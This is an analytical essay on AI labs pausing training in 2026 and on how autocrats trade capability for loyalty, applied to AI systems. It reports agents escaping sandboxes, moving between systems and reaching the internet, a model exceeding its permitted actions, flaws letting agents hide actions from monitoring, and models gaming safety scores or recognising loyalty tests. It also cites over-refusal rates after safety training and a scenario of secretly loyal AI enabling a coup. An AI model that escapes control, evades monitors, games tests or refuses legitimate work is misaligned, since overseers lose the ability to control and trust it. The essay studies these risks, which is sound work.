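On 20 September another OpenAI model, a research model, used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents look for other ways out. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the agents had escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It fixed the flaws, barred internet access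 and resumed training on 1 October.

On 22 October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

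OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do. OpenAI clearly refused to sell a newer model because it was hard to control, though it may well release a corrected version later.

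Anthropic went furthest. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Caixin's *Anthropic和Open AI同日发声关注AI安全 Anthropic暂停新模型训练至少六周* (2026). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted the time to improve alignment and to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

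| Step in 2026 | What the developer gave up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February | Nothing |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training and external hacking tests, summer | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A release planned for October |
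| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | At least six weeks |

Neither company seems to have estimated the financial cost of these steps. The length of the delays may overstate the loss, because researchers can keep working on other things while a training run is on hold. OpenAI's statement about the September pause mentions training and internal use, so its paying customers may hardly have noticed.

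### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that leading labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He proposed independent evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on how fast to go, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety.

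Inviting evaluators in does not slow the labs down, and neither does the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Gan notes that the accord calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, the labs race just as hard after signing it.

*US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), published by the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper Global Times, argued that the executives wanted to protect their market dominance, since their companies were still adding computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares. The newspaper isn't a neutral judge, because Chinese companies compete with these firms, but it was right that the executives had not yet slowed much. The delay Anthropic announced eleven weeks later is harder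 to dismiss in this way, because it held back the company's own next model.

### Incident, lead or rival?

The timing suggests that the companies paused mainly because of visible incidents. Both paused within weeks of finding that their own systems had escaped, and the September pause began on the day of the escape. Saddam Hussein also changed course after failures he could not ignore, at Fao and Mehran, though he loosened his control while the AI companies tightened theirs.

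An incident can make a developer more cautious for legal and commercial reasons, not only through fear of losing control. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it had lawsuits and regulators to worry about. Customers are also unlikely to want an agent that breaks into other people's computers. Some of the time lost to the pauses therefore went into making a product that OpenAI could sell, so the true safety tax was smaller than the length of the pauses suggests.

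The size of Anthropic's lead explains its policy better than its behaviour. If developers needed a comfortable lead to pause, their pauses should have got shorter as rivals caught up. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* says Chinese models are reportedly narrowing the cybersecurity gap with American ones, yet the most recent delay was the longest. This is only one case, and Anthropic may have felt safely ahead in other ways.

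Competitors' actions seem to have affected companies' promises more than their training. Anthropic weakened its pledge because competitors might not stop, and Altman matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators almost immediately. But OpenAI's first pause came weeks before Amodei's essay, and its second followed its own accident. Anthropic's November delay might be a response to OpenAI's earlier restraint, since a pause puts a company less far behind when a competitor has also lost time, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much that mattered.

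The race models don't capture this pattern well, because in most of them a disaster ends the game. The incidents of 2026 were serious enough to alarm the companies but left them able to repair the damage and carry on. Those warnings were fortunate, and a developer that waits for one will be safe only if its first real loss of control is small.

### No announced pause in an autocracy

In reporting up to the start of December 2026, no developer in China or any other autocracy appears to have announced a comparable pause. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that Chinese developers released 16 models in one month while Amodei was calling for restraint. A DeepSeek engineer rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

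Chinese companies have made smaller concessions. Mint's *how is China guarding its AI models?* describes a review by Moonshot, a lesser step than halting training, after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to commit assassinations and make biological weapons. Ding and Anderson report that in November, Tencent and Moonshot released new models with weaker offensive hacking skills, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model so that users could not download and alter it.

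These steps give up some capability, but probably not out of fear that the models would escape their developers' control. They followed a proposal by China's Ministry of Commerce to ban exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The same analyst thinks Beijing regards such abilities as strategic assets. Beijing may still want the strongest possible versions of these tools for itself while keeping them from foreigners.

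Chinese companies also had less reason to stop. None had reported an accident like the one at Hugging Face. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a British government test environment, but it didn't try to attack other companies' websites. Chinese companies' shortage of advanced chips also makes lost time harder to recover. A Chinese company or the Chinese government could have paused something without saying so, whereas American companies can gain goodwill by announcing a pause.

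### Would safety cost America the race?

Before most of these events, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that AI safety rules would burden American developers too little to decide the race with China. He estimated the burden of the bills then under discussion at about 1 percent, and said the next round of demands, such as independent safety audits and checks on where advanced chips are, might add "another 1%". If American developers had ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, losing 1 percent of it would leave them with 9.9 times as much. Alexander also pointed out that some people who oppose safety rules because of China support selling Nvidia's chips there, which could help China much more than the rules would.

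Some of Alexander's readers thought the figure was far too low. One objected that checking the location of chips would force companies to redesign how they sell them and run data centres, though the same reader conceded that export controls might require this anyway. Another pointed to a common proposal to cap the computing power used in a training run at the level of the last generation of models. Such a cap holds developers back more each time they install more chips. Alexander responds to proposals like this by saying that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, which would slow both countries.

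Europe's AI companies are still weak, although its politicians promised that regulation would help them compete. Critics also cite this, but it is poor evidence of how much the rules hurt them, because European technology firms were behind long before the AI rules existed.

Alexander's estimate of 1 percent, or less than four days a year, seems reasonable for publishing safety plans and running tests, but it does not cover what American companies did in 2026. OpenAI's September pause took up 3 percent of a year, and Anthropic's six weeks took up more than 11 percent. Even if much other work continued, stopping to repair a system delays a company more than reporting on it. Gan's common rule would delay the labs far more, nearly quadrupling the time they take, and his model leaves out foreign rivals.

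Whether giving up even 1 percent matters depends on how close the race is and how decisive winning would be. By the reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a country well ahead in a race that leaves much to luck can easily give up 1 percent, and probably much more. If the two countries were level and the winner took everything, giving up 1 percent might be enough to lose. Officials who believe they are in the second kind of race will resist even minor precautions, and they may believe it when it isn't true, as happened in the American missile programme of the 1950s.

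## A model of when a ruler gives up ability for loyalty

In the race models, recklessness ends in a disaster that hurts everyone. A ruler choosing a general or minister risks his own position, because an able one may overthrow him and a poor one may fail to stop an enemy from doing so. Economists and political scientists have modelled this choice for human servants, and they disagree about whether a dangerous enemy makes an able servant safer for the ruler.

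### The vizier who can pick a winner

*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) presents what the political scientist Gehlbach calls the first model of the loyalty–competence trade-off in autocracies. A dictator hires a vizier, or chief minister, to help protect him from plotters. The vizier learns something about the plotters and decides whether to stay loyal. The dictator can punish a traitor only if he survives.

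In this model, a competent vizier can tell strong plotters from weak ones. The ruler needs that knowledge to avoid wasting money on harmless enemies, but the vizier can also use it to judge when treason is safe. In an invented example, half of all plots are strong and half are weak. With the vizier's help, strong plots succeed 90 percent of the time and weak ones 10 percent. A vizier who can't tell them apart faces a 50 percent chance of punishment if he joins a plot, so he may decide against treason. A competent one joins only strong plots, which cuts that chance to 10 percent.

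The dictator can't fix this just by threatening a worse punishment, because he has to survive to carry it out. Vulnerable rulers therefore have the most reason to hire mediocre viziers. If the ruler in the example were so secure that even strong plots succeeded only 30 percent of the time, an able vizier who joined one would face a 70 percent chance of punishment, and the ruler could probably risk employing him.

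This helps with the disagreement between Quinlivan and Talmadge over skilled officers. Quinlivan thought that a trained officer would calculate the odds of a coup and decide against it. By Egorov and Sonin's reasoning, that is true only while the odds are bad. An officer who is good at judging plots will be cautious when the ruler is well guarded, but he will also recognize when the ruler is weak.

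In this model, the vizier betrays the ruler to somebody else. Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on another model in which the ruler's right-hand man can try to take power himself, which is closer to what Diem's generals did.

### Plotters inherit the war

Competence in Egorov and Sonin's model is the ability to judge enemies, not to defeat them. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, object that this understates the harm a bad vizier can do, since a ruler who might lose a war because of him would be much less eager to save on his pay. In their own model, competence is the ability to win battles. The ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources to give him, and the general then decides whether to attempt a coup. Whoever is in charge afterwards faces an external threat, which can be a foreign army or a rebellion.

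Let k be the army's strength, which is the general's competence multiplied by his resources. A coup succeeds with probability k/(k + 1), where the 1 stands for the ruler's own guards, and the army defeats a threat of size T with probability k/(k + T). The general values ruling the country at 1 and his position under the present ruler at b, and a coup attempt costs him c. His two options are worth

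loyalty = b × k/(k + T)

coup = k/(k + 1) × k/(k + T) − c

The general needs to beat the enemy in both cases, so a larger T makes both options less attractive. But the cost of the coup stays the same, so if the enemy is dangerous enough, he would be risking a coup for power he would probably lose at once.

McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with b = 0.25 and c = 0.30, and compare a small threat of 1 with a large threat of 4. Against the large threat, the ruler does best with an army of strength 4, after accounting for its cost. Its general gets 0.125 from loyalty and 0.10 from a coup, so he stays loyal. With the same army and the small threat, he gets 0.20 from loyalty and 0.34 from a coup, so he rebels. A ruler who knows the threat is small would prefer an army of strength 3, but can safely allow a strength of only about 2.2.

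A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always avoid a coup, though he sometimes has to keep his army weak to do so. He is at greater risk if only the general knows the size of the threat. The table gives his chance of survival under the same formulas.

| Strength of the army | Threat is small | Threat is large |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.2 | 69%, general stays loyal | 35%, general stays loyal |
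| 4 | 4%, general attempts a coup | 50%, general stays loyal |

The figure is only 4 percent because the ruler has to defeat the coup and then face the enemy without his general, who in this example is sixteen times as competent as he is. Overestimating the enemy is a much worse mistake than underestimating it, so even a ruler who is fairly sure that the threat is large gives the army slightly less than it needs. A ruler who is fairly sure that the threat is small gives only what is safe.

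This could explain why Saddam waited until 1986 to loosen his control, although Iran had threatened him since 1981. His generals had an obvious interest in telling him that they needed more freedom, so he had little reason to believe them. After Fao fell, he no longer had to rely on their word. McMahon and Slantchev's model can also explain Talmadge and Piplani's finding that coups become less likely in long wars, because a ruler and his officers can hardly disagree for years about whether a war is serious. Talmadge and Piplani's own explanation, that war makes plotting harder, fits the data equally well.

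The model ends once somebody has faced the threat, but a real ruler still has to deal with the army he built. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that he may be in grave danger if the threat suddenly disappears, and might prefer to keep the conflict going. Saddam was in roughly this position when Iran accepted a ceasefire in 1988.

### Good generals, small budgets

McMahon and Slantchev also deny that rulers choose incompetent commanders on purpose. In their view, competence costs the ruler nothing, while weapons and troops are expensive. A ruler who fears an able general does better to keep him and give him fewer weapons and troops than to appoint an incompetent one who will waste them. They therefore expect a ruler to keep good commanders after a war, whereas Talmadge's account implies that he will replace them once the enemy has gone.

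McMahon and Slantchev tested this on the 27 men other than Saddam who held posts in Iraq's high command in 1987 or 1988. In the first few years after the war, 11 kept the same position and 8 were promoted. Two retired, one died in combat and one died in an accident. They could not trace the other four. Even if Saddam had purged all four, he would have kept 76 percent of the men who were still alive.

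That is hard to reconcile with Talmadge's account, in which Saddam quickly removed much of the Republican Guard's successful leadership. Some details do support her. According to the appendix, *Iraqi Senior Military Leadership from 1987/88*, the four untraced men had all commanded army corps, so the missing cases are concentrated among officers who commanded troops. Mahir Abd al-Rashid, whose Seventh Corps helped retake Fao, had to retire even though he was the father-in-law of Saddam's son Qusay. Many of the men who stayed were staff officers or administrators, including the head of political guidance and the supervisor of military industries. But the commander of the guard forces also kept his job until at least 1990, which counts against Talmadge unless the men she means served below him.

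Both accounts may be partly right. Saddam could have kept most of his senior generals while removing the field commanders he feared. He could also have left a general in his post but stopped him from holding exercises or giving orders freely, and a list of appointments would not show these limits.

If McMahon and Slantchev are right, a ruler would want the most capable AI system available and would limit the computing power, money or weapons it could use, rather than choose a weaker system. He would still be giving up capability for control, but outsiders who tested only the system would not see the loss.

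### An army that stands aside

McMahon and Slantchev assume that a general who does not attempt a coup will fight for his ruler. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that the general can also do nothing and let a popular uprising or a rebellion succeed. A competent army can often survive intact under the new government. Paine thinks dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason, and less because of coups.

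This weakens the case for building a competent army even where a coup is unlikely, since the army may not protect the ruler. Paine therefore expects rulers to put competence first only in narrow circumstances. A competent army will fight for the ruler when the outsiders are radicals who threaten everyone in the regime's elite, because its officers then have no good alternative.

Tunisia in 2011 fits the general idea, since the officers who abandoned Ben Ali lost little by doing so. South Vietnam fits less well. Its officers had strong reasons to fear a communist victory, so by Paine's reasoning Thieu could have trusted a capable army to fight. He allowed a capable army near the northern border but not in most of the country. American protection may explain this before 1973, but not in the two years afterwards. An ineffective army can also fail to defend its ruler, as Bashar al-Asad's did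 in Syria in 2024.

### A simple version of the choice

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It does not come from any of these papers or estimate a real ruler's risks. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists behind the vizier model called it a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. The model here is even smaller, so that warning applies to it more strongly.

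Let p be the chance that a ruler's own servant removes him during some period, and q the chance that he loses power through a foreign defeat. If the two risks are independent, then

survival = (1 − p)(1 − q)

The ruler can have an able servant, with p = 0.20 and q = 0.10, or a safe one, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.20. The servant could be a general or an AI system. The ruler survives with probability 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 with the able servant and 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 with the safe one, so he chooses the safe one. This raises his risk of falling to a foreign enemy from 0.10 to 0.20 but cuts his risk at home from 0.20 to 0.05.

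In general, he gives up ability for loyalty when

(1 − p of the safe)(1 − q of the safe) > (1 − p of the able)(1 − q of the able)

Dividing both sides by (1 − p of the able) and by (1 − q of the safe) gives

(1 − p of the safe)/(1 − p of the able) > (1 − q of the able)/(1 − q of the safe)

The left side is the safety he gains at home, and the right side is the protection he loses abroad. With the starting numbers, the left side is about 1.19 and the right side about 1.13. When all the risks are small, the condition is roughly that the safe servant lowers p by more than he raises q.

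The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

| Situation | Survival with the able servant | Survival with the safe servant | Gain at home | Loss abroad | Ruler chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.72 | 0.76 | 1.19 | 1.13 | Safe |
| Stronger rival | 0.56 | 0.475 | 1.19 | 1.40 | Able |
| Stronger rival, but only three defeats in ten cost him power | 0.728 | 0.8075 | 1.19 | 1.07 | Safe |
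| Starting rival, but he thinks the able servant is almost as loyal | 0.846 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.13 | Able |

### A stronger rival

Suppose the rival grows stronger, so that q rises to 0.30 with the able servant and 0.50 with the safe one. The ruler now survives with probability 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 if he chooses the able servant, and 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 if he chooses the safe one. He no longer gives up ability for loyalty, even though his servants are as dangerous as before.

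Saddam made this change after losing Fao and Mehran in 1986, when Iran seemed able to bring him down. Stalin eventually made the same change in October 1942, when he restored sole authority to his commanders.

A stronger rival has this effect only if the able servant would make a difference. Suppose the enemy is so powerful that q is 0.60 with the able servant and 0.65 with the safe one. The ruler's chance of survival is then 0.32 with the able servant and about 0.33 with the safe one, so he again gives up ability for loyalty. Iraq before 2003 may have been such a case. Even a much better Iraqi army would probably have lost to the United States, and until then Saddam would have had to live with the risk that it would overthrow him. Rivalry should therefore reduce a ruler's willingness to give up ability for loyalty most when the two sides are close enough for his choice to decide the outcome.

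### Defeats that a ruler can survive

The model has so far assumed that every defeat removes the ruler from power. If only three defeats in ten do so, the stronger rival's q falls from 0.30 to 0.09 with the able servant and from 0.50 to 0.15 with the safe one. The ruler's chance of survival is then 0.80 × 0.91 = 0.728 with the able servant and 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.8075 with the safe one. He again chooses the safe servant, although his army is just as likely to lose as before. With these numbers, he does so as long as fewer than about 64 percent of defeats would remove him.

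Saddam kept power after his defeat in 1991, and he did not reform his army again. Thieu's case is slightly different because the Americans also made defeat less likely, but their protection similarly made his bad generals less dangerous to him. The same reasoning applies to a war that may never happen. If Xi thinks he can choose whether to fight over Taiwan, he can multiply the risk of defeat by the chance that he fights at all, and a weakened high command then looks much less dangerous to him.

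This is also where the numbers depend most on the ruler's goal. He might stay in office after losing a war over territory and still regard the loss as a catastrophe. A ruler who cared enough about winning would choose the able servant even if the safe one gave him a better chance of staying in office.

### A servant who seems harmless

Return to the first rival, and suppose the ruler believes that the able servant's p is only 0.06. His expected chance of survival is 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.846 if he chooses ability, and still 0.76 if he chooses safety. Choosing safety would gain him one percentage point of loyalty but raise his risk of defeat abroad by ten points. He would choose it only if fewer than about one defeat in ten would remove him from power.

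North Vietnam's leaders were in this position. They trusted officers whom the party had raised, so they let them train, argue and command.

The ruler acts on his estimate of p, which may be wrong. If the servant's true p is still 0.20, the ruler's chance of survival is 0.72, four percentage points lower than with the safe servant, and he may get no warning until the servant moves against him. Hafez al-Asad built up the Defence Companies to protect himself and gave them to his brother, who then confronted him in the middle of Damascus. For AI, much depends on whether a ruler would estimate a capable system's p as closer to 0.20 or 0.06.

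### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the two risks as independent, but often they are not. If McMahon and Slantchev are right about inherited wars, a stronger rival also makes the able servant safer. If his p falls from 0.20 to 0.10 when q rises to 0.30, the ruler survives with probability 0.63 rather than 0.56, which further strengthens the case for ability.

A stronger rival can also raise the danger. Coup attempts are more common during civil wars, and Stalin seems to have believed that an enemy abroad had recruited traitors among his officers. If the rival pushes the able servant's p above about 0.32 while the safe one's stays at 0.05, the ruler still gives up ability for loyalty. This plausibly explains why Stalin responded to the German invasion by bringing the commissars back in July 1941.

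Paine's argument affects q, because an able servant lowers the danger from outside only if he is willing to fight. A general, for example, may not fight if he thinks he could keep his job under the new regime. If doubts about the able servant's willingness raise his q from 0.30 to more than about 0.41 against the stronger rival, the ruler again prefers the safe servant.

Real rulers also have more than two servants to choose from. The rulers Quinlivan studied kept fairly capable armies and surrounded them with guards. If guards could bring the able servant's p down to 0.10 while raising his q only to 0.12, the ruler's chance of survival would be about 0.79, higher than with either of the original servants. Saddam seems to have sought such a compromise when he strengthened the Republican Guard and set up another guard behind it. The starting values leave out these compromises, so they may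 overstate the need to sacrifice ability for loyalty.

Changing servants can be dangerous too, since removing an able general may provoke the coup the ruler fears. Turning a safe army into an able one takes time, and Saddam needed about two years to rebuild the Guard. A ruler who thinks he can make that change after a war starts will keep the safe servant longer.

The hardest problem is that nobody, including the ruler, knows p and q. A scholar can always choose a p high enough to make the formula agree with what a ruler did. The model is therefore useful for prediction only if the evidence for p is independent of the choice being predicted, as with Talmadge's two signs that a ruler fears his officers. There is no comparable record for AI systems.

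## How AI systems differ from armies as a threat to a ruler

A ruler can use the long history of coups to judge how much to fear his generals, but he has no such history for AI. AI also differs from an army in how much capability he must give up to control it, how he can enforce that control and what he could use the system for. Some of these differences would make him more willing to accept a weaker system, but more of them would push him towards a stronger one.

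### No AI system has overthrown a ruler

Hafez al-Asad took power in a coup, so he knew from experience what officers could do. No AI system is known to have removed a ruler or tried to, so the outward signs of a ruler's fear that Talmadge uses, such as past coups and inherited officers, have no equivalent for AI.

Rulers have no precedent for being removed by an AI system, which should make them less cautious. In the survival formula, such a ruler will probably put the AI's chance of removing him close to zero and choose the more capable system. Forethought expects something similar in armed forces that are hurrying to automate. If someone objects that the rush makes a coup more likely, others will find it "easy to dismiss this as theoretical and speculative". Diem could not have dismissed the risk of a coup that way after the 1960 attempt against him.

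AI has no known record of betraying rulers, but this is weak evidence that it is safe. As far as anyone knows, no ruler has yet let an AI command his troops or run his security service, so no AI has had much opportunity to betray one.

A ruler may also fear AI as a weapon for people he already distrusts, and threats from such people have many precedents. In a scenario that Forethought sets in 2030, the head of an American government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them make every later system secretly loyal to him, including the army's drones and tanks. No outside body can detect this, because the project's AI is far ahead of everyone else's. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House. This would be familiar to a ruler who has lived through a coup, except that an engineer leads it instead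 of a general. The scenario gives a ruler reason to watch closely who builds and commands his AI, but no particular reason to want a less capable system.

No AI has ever brought down a government. If one did, other rulers could very quickly change their estimates of the threat. For now, the lack of a precedent favours capability over control.

### What safety training does to ability

AI researchers can test the same model before and after training it to be safer, which is close to fighting the same war with and without a coup-proofed army, something nobody can do. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that such training can cause large performance losses, but they also give reasons to doubt the claim in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) that it will "inevitably" sacrifice general performance.

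Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took an open 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason step by step, and trained it further on 1,000 examples of how to answer harmful questions. In one set of examples, a short, fixed thought led straight to a refusal. In the other, the model reasoned at length before answering. The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they left the model worse at science and mathematics than it was before it had been trained to reason. The longer examples reduced harmful answers much less, but they also did much less damage to the model's science and mathematics.

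Huang and colleagues noticed that the longer examples hardly hurt one model, which came from the same family as the model that wrote them. They guessed that a model loses less capability when its safety examples resemble its own way of writing. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had a smaller model rewrite the examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten versions.

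Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the training itself. They used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for recognising a harmful request, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning and the answer consistent, and offering something useful. They also trained the model on reasoning problems at the same time. Suppose that s is the change that safety training would make to the model at some step, and r is the change that would most improve its reasoning. They replace s with

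s′ = s − [min(0, s·r) / |r|²] r

When the two changes conflict, s·r is negative, and the formula removes the part of s that works against r. Otherwise it leaves s unchanged. For example, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−1, 2), then s′ is (0, 2), so the model still gets safer but no longer gets worse at reasoning. This is exact only for very small steps, and small losses can still accumulate over a long training run.

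The table gives the main results. Each study used its own tests, so scores can be compared only within a row or between rows from the same study and model.

| Study | Model and training | Ability before | Ability after | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion parameters, short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 | Harmful answers fall from 60.4% to 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Same model, longer reasoning | 63.4 | 56.3 | Harmful answers fall from 60.4% to 30.8% |
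| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion, short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 | Safe answers rise from 38.3% to 99.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | Same model, refusals in its own words | 57.8 | 48.7 | Safe answers rise from 38.3% to 96.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion, rewards and corrected steps | 73.4 | 73.8 | Average safety score rises from 65.8 to 94.3 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion, same method | 86.6 | 85.3 | Safe final answers rise from 94.6% to 98.8% |

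The loss therefore ranges from 39 points to zero and seems to depend heavily on the method. The worst figures come from crude training on fairly small models, and a competent developer would probably lose much less. The last row needs some care because it comes from a single test of general knowledge, and a model could keep its knowledge while getting worse at harder work.

Average scores also don't show how often safety training makes a model refuse harmless requests. Sun and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model harmless questions that sounded harmful. It refused 4.7 percent before safety training and 47.7 percent afterwards. With added training meant to correct this, it still refused 22.3 percent. The questions were chosen to be confusing, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower, but a ruler would not keep an officer who refused a fifth of his legitimate orders because they sounded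 improper.

New abilities can also undo earlier safety training. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, training for reasoning raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent. A ruler who wanted each new model to be both stronger and safe would have to repeat the safety training and accept its drawbacks each time, much as rulers must keep coup-proofing their armies.

The financial cost of AI safety rules looks small. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that the first round of American rules would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a leading model. The tests themselves might add 0.1 percent, but people at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would make the real figure about ten times higher.

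### Would control pay for itself?

All three experiments measured whether a model refuses harmful requests. A ruler mostly wants a system that does what he says and stops when he tells it to. None of the experiments tested that, and a model that has learned to refuse may be harder for him to direct. Making a model controllable could therefore reduce its capability by more or less than any figure in the table.

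There is a good argument that the safety tax would be low, because a system that nobody can direct is not very useful. An army that ignores its orders can't carry out a plan, however brave its soldiers are. Few customers would have wanted the model that OpenAI shelved in 2026 for overstepping its limits. Much of the work that makes AI controllable also makes it function, and a ruler would fund that work without seeing it as a sacrifice.

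This argument applies better to everyday obedience than to a rare betrayal. Rifaat al-Asad's Defence Companies protected the regime for years before they became a danger to it. Guarding against such a betrayal requires constant restrictions, such as having a person approve each decision, and these can slow down a system even when it is behaving well. Of the available safety measures, such restrictions are the closest equivalent of coup-proofing, but researchers have measured their effect on performance the least.

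If a ruler can control an AI system without making it much less capable, he doesn't have to choose between safety and capability. He may then want both, as North Vietnam's leaders did with their army. Measurements so far suggest that making a system refuse requests reduces its capability little, but they don't settle whether the same is true of making it controllable.

### What holds an officer

Rulers keep officers loyal through kinship, pay, shared guilt and fear of punishment. Good equivalents for AI are hard to find.

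Appointing relatives helps protect a ruler largely because they are likely to fall with him. An AI has no family and, as far as anyone can tell, nothing to lose from a change of government. The nearest substitute is to put a relative in charge of the company that builds it, but that gives only the relative a reason to be loyal. However, the size of a ruler's tribe or sect would no longer limit his trusted manpower. If he had one AI system he could rely on, he could make as many copies as his computers could run.

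Pay has a rough counterpart in the rewards of reinforcement learning, but a ruler pays officers to keep serving, while developers reward a model during training to change how it behaves later. Once the model is at work, it doesn't need to be paid. This helps a ruler who is short of money, but it also means he can't regain a system's loyalty by raising its pay, as Bashar al-Asad tried to do with his soldiers in his last week in power.

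Shared guilt has no obvious counterpart for AI systems. When Saddam Hussein made party officials take part in executions in 1979, he gave them a reason to fear whoever might replace him. An AI that helped with a massacre would have no comparable reason to fear the next government, which might well keep using it.

Veitch (2025), who teaches law at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI agents don't respond to threats as people do. Governments guide people by threatening to punish them, and autocracies are particularly practised at it. But the police can't imprison an AI agent or frighten it into a confession, and it may be able to copy itself or move across borders. Veitch also thinks a regime can't rely on the virtues it tries to teach its citizens, such as honour and sacrifice, because an AI can only simulate them. He concludes that "'machine loyalty'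 will, in human terms, be no loyalty at all", and that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run.

Veitch is probably right that threats will not work in the usual way. Operators can delete or retrain a model, but this deters it only if it anticipates the punishment and tries to avoid it, which also gives it a reason to hide its disobedience. But his conclusion is too strong. A ruler needs loyalty for the reliable behaviour it produces, and he can't know what his officers really feel either. Many South Vietnamese officers presumably joined Diem's secret party to advance their careers.

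Training can also change a model's behaviour without any threat. Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten examples could get a model to start refusing harmful requests. They suspect that the training mainly activates something the model already knows. Making an officer loyal takes far more effort, but later training may undo behaviour that a model learned from so few examples.

Veitch's point matters most when training has failed. An officer who hates his ruler may still stay in his barracks for fear of being shot, but an AI that has turned against its ruler may have no similar deterrent. A ruler who took this difference seriously would demand more certainty about an AI's loyalty than about a general's, and might accept a less capable AI to get it.

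### Testing an AI for loyalty

A ruler can have his engineers copy an AI, put the copies through thousands of simulated coups, read the reasoning they write down and go back to an earlier version if he dislikes the results. He could never do this to a general, who would also work out what so many tests were for. Suppose an AI would betray the ruler in one of every 1,000 situations that gave it a real chance. A thousand realistic tests would miss this about 37 percent of the time, and 3,000 tests about 5 percent.

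An AI might work it out too, and then running many tests would be of little use. A model can also give a correct answer after faulty reasoning. On a set of risky questions used by Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 gave safe final answers 94.6 percent of the time, but its written reasoning met the test's standard only 38.0 percent of the time. Their training raised the second figure to 73.0 percent. They also warn that if developers reward a model with a single safety score, it can learn to earn the score without becoming safer. Someone testing for disloyalty would face the same problem, though none of these faults is itself disloyalty.

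Secret loyalties would be even harder to find. Forethought notes that developers can already train a model to deceive its users, but says the deception is so far basic and easy to discover. It expects more advanced systems to be able to hide their loyalties much better, although detection methods will also improve. Auditors may have weaker AI than the developer they are checking, or may not be allowed to see the model's internal workings and training data.

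If that is right, a ruler has a direct reason to prefer a less capable system, because he can detect its disloyalty more easily. An able AI might know when treason would succeed, like the able vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model, and it might also be better at passing the tests meant to catch it.

A ruler also can't do the testing himself. He needs engineers who are skilled enough to understand the system and loyal enough to report what they find. A loyal relative who knows nothing about AI can't audit a model, and an expert might hide something in it. The ruler therefore faces the same trade-off between loyalty and competence when he chooses who tests his AI systems.

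Some coup-proofing methods might carry over to AI. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, which resembles counterbalancing, and that no one person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It wrote these recommendations for democracies. An autocrat would probably accept the first and reject the second, because the second would restrain him.

Rival AI systems may be poor counterweights, though. De Bruin found that parallel forces resist coups largely because they have something to lose, and an AI may not. Copies of one model would also share its faults, so one hidden loyalty could affect them all. Keeping systems apart, as Thieu tried to do with his commanders, may not work either, since the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to exchange messages.

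### Replacing the men he fears

Like the people who serve a ruler, an AI system might turn on him, but it might also replace them. In their Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider such replacement one of the main ways AI could help someone seize or keep power.

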